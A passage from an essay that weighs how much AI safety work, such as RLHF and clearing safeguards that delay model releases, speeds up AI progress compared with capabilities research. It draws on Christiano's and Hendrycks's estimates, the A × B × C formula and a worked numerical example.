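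Christiano returned to the subject after GPT-4 came out, in an interview with Patel titled *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He said that RLHF was very simple compared with many other ideas and that he had pretty much expected it to happen at some point, so his own work was "mostly a case of acceleration". He added that if ChatGPT had not caused a stir, GPT-4 might have, or failing that a GPT-4.5.

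He still expected the field to make up half of the lost time later, or perhaps two-thirds, because a delay creates an overhang. A delay of 13 to 17 weeks would therefore leave a net delay of four to nine weeks. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that delaying ChatGPT would have delayed the entire field by the same amount.

Christiano also estimated his own effect in a footnote he added to his post long after publishing it. He "wildly" guessed that his part in RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. He placed himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI at the time, but not the top ten.

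A few days is far less than the four to eight weeks or more that Habryka's estimates imply for RLHF, but Christiano was guessing at one person's contribution, and Irving, Lowe and many others also worked on the method. His guess also includes language model training, which he considered a more serious way for safety-minded people to have sped up AI than RLHF. He gave no separate figure for RLHF.

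## Estimates of which effect is larger

In an exchange with Paul Christiano, Dan Hendrycks granted that companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe, so a safety improvement can hasten dangerous AI even if it doesn't make a model more capable. But he called this "a very small effect compared with the effect of directly working on capabilities". He did, however, blame an alignment team for bringing ChatGPT forward.

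He gave no calculation, but in support he argued that anyone who worried about every slight acceleration would also have to stop discussing the risks of AI, because doing so draws attention, and perhaps investment, to the field. That is a good reason not to abandon safety research over small effects, but it doesn't show that the effect of an earlier release is small.

Hendrycks's method for separating safety from capabilities could not have measured how much clearing release blockers speeds up AI progress. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general ability that is a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. They advise researchers to measure how much a method improves both a safety score and a standard test of ability, such as the share of photographs a model labels correctly. Their example is anomaly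 detection, in which a model recognizes inputs unlike any it has seen before. More accurate image models also tend to be better at this, so a researcher can raise the safety score by making the model more accurate. Other methods improve detection but leave accuracy about the same, and Hendrycks and Mazeika regard those as the clearer gains for safety.

The cyber filter in the invented example would get a perfect score on this test. It doesn't change the model's abilities, so its externality is zero, even though the earlier release could bring the next model forward by five days.

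Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss earlier deployment only briefly, in reply to the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy too soon. They answer that many companies had no credible safety effort, and that the field should be on guard in future. They add that developers sometimes cannot feasibly add safety features late in development, and then have no choice but to deploy without them. If developers usually release anyway, safety work rarely changes the release date, and Hendrycks's estimate of "very small" is easy to believe. That estimate is harder to assume in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic have held back models for weeks or months.

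### Faults that keep customers away

Christiano thought Hendrycks underestimated the commercial value of safety work. He argued that machine-learning systems are too unreliable for many uses, so any robustness research that works in practice makes products more valuable. He disagreed even more strongly about honesty, which Hendrycks had listed among the topics without externalities. Christiano replied that confident false statements were a major obstacle to many applications, including any kind of deployment by Google.

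They were partly using words differently. Hendrycks used "honesty" to mean that a model reports what it internally represents as true. He distinguished this from truthfulness, which also requires accuracy, and he counted accuracy as a capability. But customers may pay for honesty even in his narrow sense. For example, a law firm might refuse to use a model that answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly but doesn't flag its guesses. If the model's internal signals show when it is guessing, it could be trained to flag those answers. That training wouldn't increase the number of questions it can answer, but the firm might then buy it.

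Hendrycks accepted that safety work can make a product more valuable. He focused on general capabilities because researchers can measure them and he considered them a dominant factor in AI development.

Despite this dispute, Christiano also expected the overall effect to be small. He guessed that if 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1 percent. He thought an extra 10 percent of people working on capabilities would speed it up by about 3 percent. Over a year, that is less than four days of extra progress from the safety researchers, compared with about 11 from the capabilities researchers.

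These two rough guesses are the closest anyone has come to a direct comparison, and they imply that capabilities research has at least three times the effect for the same number of people. Christiano said that the facts of a particular case should take precedence over such guesses. His 1 percent figure for safety research includes every way it might speed up AI, such as accidental discoveries that improve models, so on his view earlier releases must account for less than 1 percent.

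### The A × B × C estimate

Christiano complained that people who worried about such side effects rarely offered even a rough calculation. A comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, apparently also his, supplied one. It compares the harm that safety researchers do by speeding up AI with the good that they do by making it safer:

harm ÷ good = *A* × *B* × *C*

- *A* is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. The comment puts it at 1 or 10 percent, depending on how broadly one defines the field.
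- *B* is how much these researchers speed up capabilities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly, if they ignore side effects when choosing projects. The guess is 10 percent.
- *C* is how bad it is to speed up capabilities by a month, compared with how good it is to speed up safety research by a month. The guess is 10.

*C* is above 1 because safety research is only part of what prepares the world for powerful AI. If it makes up a tenth of all such preparation, losing a month of all preparation does ten times as much harm as gaining a month of safety research does good. With these inputs, the product is between 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 and 0.1 × 0.1 × 10, so the harm is 1 to 10 percent of the benefit.

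The author then noticed that he had counted safety research as a tenth of what makes AI safer, but capabilities research as the whole of what brings powerful AI closer. He thought capabilities research accounted for less than 30 percent, with the rest coming from factors such as better computing hardware, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people. This lowered his own estimate of the harm to about 1 percent of the good.

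He expected people to disagree mainly about *B*. It seemed to him that many people in AI safety put it near 1, and some put it near 10 for the best alignment work.

| *B* | Harm as a share of the good | The same if research is 30 percent of what brings AI closer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 10 percent | 0.3 to 3 percent |
| 1 | 10 to 100 percent | 3 to 30 percent |
| 10 | 1 to 10 times the good | 30 percent to 3 times the good |

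He thought side effects would be worth considering at *B* = 1 and a major factor in choosing a project at *B* = 10.

One argument for a high *B* came from a participant in the exchange with Hendrycks, who thought that people concerned with safety had an unusual share of the most valuable ideas. They try to picture advanced AI in detail and look for designs more interesting than a larger network. RLHF was one example, and research into the inner workings of models might become another if it inspired better network designs. Christiano answered that such clever ideas mostly don't matter. In his view, the field has persistently overrated them and underrated paying for larger training runs. Safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by correcting this mistake early, above all by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, and that was deliberate capabilities work. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues that most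 measured efficiency gains depended on scale gives his view some support, although the largest of those gains came from the transformer, which was a clever idea.

Only *B* is directly relevant to the comparison between clearing release blockers and capabilities research. It compares one safety researcher with one capabilities researcher, but it covers all safety research, including work on problems that weren't holding up a release. *A* concerns the size of the safety field, and *C* depends on how one values time.

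The correction for the other causes of progress makes sense if safety researchers speed up AI by contributing to research, which is only part of what drives progress. But clearing a release blocker works largely through the other 70 percent, since a release gives people experience with a product and helps to pay for chips. If Christiano's guess is right, it reduces the expected effect of a capabilities researcher, but it doesn't reduce the effect of an earlier release by the same proportion.

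### Fifty people for a year

No estimate from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the two effects directly. Wei Dai called them similar without giving numbers. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how progress responds to computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues how it responds to research effort, but neither group considered safety problems that delay a release.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a newer forecast on a related question, predicts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research, because capabilities work offers clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The author spent about a week on the forecast and advises readers to take it lightly. Even if it is right about safety research as a whole, work on release blockers may be an exception. A developer can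 measure how many harmful requests a filter stops, and OpenAI has already used AI agents to find holes in its own sandboxes.

This hypothetical case shows which numbers we would need to compare the two effects directly. Suppose a developer can assign 50 people for a year to work either on a safeguard that is delaying a release or on capabilities research. Every value in the middle column is an assumption.

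| Input | Assumed value | Nearest real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales while the model is available | $10 billion a year | Anthropic's run rate grew by about $10 billion in October 2026, from all causes |
| Delay avoided | Three months | About four months for the whole hold on Mythos |
| Share of extra sales spent on research computing | Half | 36 percent of Anthropic's sales, on average, in the first half of 2026 |
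| Research computing budget | $40 billion a year | About $12 billion a year at Anthropic's rate in the same period |
| Response of progress to research computing | 0.3 to 0.6 | Computing has a share of about two-thirds in the research-effort formula |
| Existing capabilities researchers | 2,000 | Staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year |
| Response of progress to researchers | 0.3 | Christiano's guess |
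| Chance that the safeguard decides the release date | 50 percent | Unknown |

A response of 0.3 means that 1 percent more of an input makes progress 0.3 percent faster. The estimate assumes that the 50 newcomers are as good as the 2,000 researchers and bring no chips.

If the release date depends on the safeguard, the safeguard adds three months of extra sales, worth $2.5 billion. Half of this, $1.25 billion, goes to research computing and adds 3.1 percent to the yearly budget. Progress is then 0.9 to 1.9 percent faster for a year, a gain of three to seven days. If there is only an even chance that the date depends on the safeguard, the average gain is two to three days. As capabilities researchers, the same 50 people would increase the staff by 2.5 percent and speed up progress by 0.75 percent, which saves about three days in a year.

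The two uses of the team have nearly equal effects, but only because of the inputs chosen. The estimate for the sales side roughly matches Christiano's figure of less than a week for a similar one-year increase in AI investment. His figure is also a guess, so the match shows only that this case isn't unusual.

The sales calculation has a simpler form if the developer spends an extra dollar in the same way as an average one:

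days gained = response × days of earlier release × (extra sales ÷ other sales)

In the example, the research budget is $40 billion and takes half of all sales. Sales are therefore $80 billion a year, close to Anthropic's run rate at the end of October 2026. The new model increases sales by an eighth, so selling it 91 days earlier pays for about 11 extra days of research computing. At a response of 0.3 to 0.6, these produce three to seven days of progress. If the model increased sales by a tenth instead, a three-month delay would set progress back three to five days, whether the company sold $8 billion a year or $80 billion.

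The assumption about the extra dollar is the weakest part, because in 2026 Anthropic was short of chips rather than money. A smaller developer that spends its income as it arrives would fit the formula better.

### Changes that reverse the order

With a response to computing of 0.45, the middle of the range, the safeguard gains an average of 2.6 days and the capabilities work gains 2.7. The safeguard would gain more than the capabilities work if it brought the release forward by 98 days instead of 91. Larger changes to a single input make one gain clearly larger than the other.

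| Change to the example | Safeguard | Capabilities work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 days | 2.7 days |
| The safeguard saves three weeks, not three months | 0.6 days | 2.7 days |
| Half of the extra sales would have gone to the developer's older model | 1.3 days | 2.7 days |
| 36 percent of extra sales goes to research computing | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |
| The developer can't get more chips in time | 0 days | 2.7 days |
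| The safeguard certainly decides the date | 5.1 days | 2.7 days |
| Ten people are enough | 2.6 days | 0.5 days |
| The developer already has 4,000 capabilities researchers | 2.6 days | 1.4 days |
| The developer has only 500 | 2.6 days | 11 days |

Several of the changes that favor capabilities work match conditions in late 2026 quite well. Chips were scarce, customers were still buying older models, and large developers could fix many problems within weeks. If both the 36 percent and the loss of half the extra sales apply, the safeguard gains less than one day.

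Growth in research staff, by contrast, makes clearing release blockers relatively more effective. If the number of capabilities researchers doubles every year, adding 50 makes half as much difference a year later, while the effect of a release depends on the ratio of new sales to old and need not shrink. But clearing a release blocker may also take more people each year, as models become harder to secure. Judging by how many people Anthropic moved to such work in 2026, a team of ten is probably too small to clear one.

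How much additional researchers speed up progress is also uncertain. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, has argued that many people can work on separate parts of capabilities research at once, whereas alignment research has to proceed step by step. The A × B × C commenter disagreed and thought Soares had offered no real evidence. If Soares is right about capabilities, 0.3 is too low. At 0.6, the 50 newcomers would save 5.5 days.

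The example also leaves out some consequences of each choice. An earlier release may provide useful data or impress investors, and these effects could be larger than the effect of the sales. Capabilities research also lets the next model go on sale earlier, but at the same rates, selling it 2.7 days sooner would produce only about 0.15 days of further progress.

The largest omission is safeguards that let training start. In the example, releasing a model one day earlier gains 0.04 to 0.08 days of progress through sales. Shortening a training pause by one day can gain up to a full day, roughly 13 to 27 times as much. Preparing safeguards that had a 50% chance of preventing an 11-day pause like OpenAI's would gain up to 5.5 days on average. Because this gain doesn't come through sales, its comparison with capabilities research doesn't depend on customers or chip suppliers.

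### Per person, per dollar or per problem

The 50 people produce about the same gain in either job, but research produces less gain per dollar because researchers also need chips.

In the dispute over ChatGPT, one commenter estimated that a new employee costs $900,000, including equipment. At that price, the team of 50 costs $45 million a year. The developer's 2,000 existing researchers share $40 billion of computing, an average of $20 million each. Giving 50 new researchers the same amount would cost another $1 billion. This would increase both staff and computing by 2.5 percent and gain the developer five to eight days for about $1.05 billion, or 0.5 to 0.8 days per $100 million. The safeguard team gains two to three days for $45 million, or about four to eight days per $100 million.

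The safeguard looks cheap because customers pay for the chips. The developer spends an average of $625 million from the extra sales on computing. Including that spending raises the total cost to $670 million and lowers the gain to 0.3 to 0.5 days per $100 million, which reverses the ranking and puts capabilities research ahead. A donor who pays only the salaries would correctly leave out the customers' money, while an economist who wants to know what society spends on each day of progress would correctly include it.

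Counting solved problems is less informative because problems differ so much in importance. In the example, solving one decisive release blocker saves three to seven days. If the 50 capabilities researchers found ten useful methods in a year, each would save about a quarter of a day. On that basis, a typical solved blocker saves far more time than a typical new method, but a few methods, such as the transformer, matter enormously. Safety problems also vary in importance. Many don't delay any release, and a model like GPT-6.1 Astra may need several solutions before it can be released any earlier.

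The example overstates the industry-wide gain from sales if the developer wins customers from a rival. Suppose half of the $10 billion would otherwise have gone to a competitor that spends the same share of its income on research. The industry then gets only half of the extra research computing, and the average gain from the safeguard falls from 2.6 days to about 1.3. A training method, by contrast, can spread to competitors and speed up their work too. Measuring the gain for the whole industry therefore usually favors capabilities research, unless other developers can copy the safeguard as easily as the method.

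The example may still be compatible with Christiano's low figure for safety research in general. The safeguard team gains between 0.6 and 1.2 times as much as it would in capabilities research, so its *B* is about 1. But this team was chosen for the example because its work had an even chance of deciding a release date. If only one safety researcher in ten has a job like that, and the others don't affect the pace of AI at all, the average *B* for the field is about 0.1. Nobody has counted how many safety researchers work on problems that hold up a release. If the share is close to one in two, the average *B* would be several times as high as Christiano's figure.
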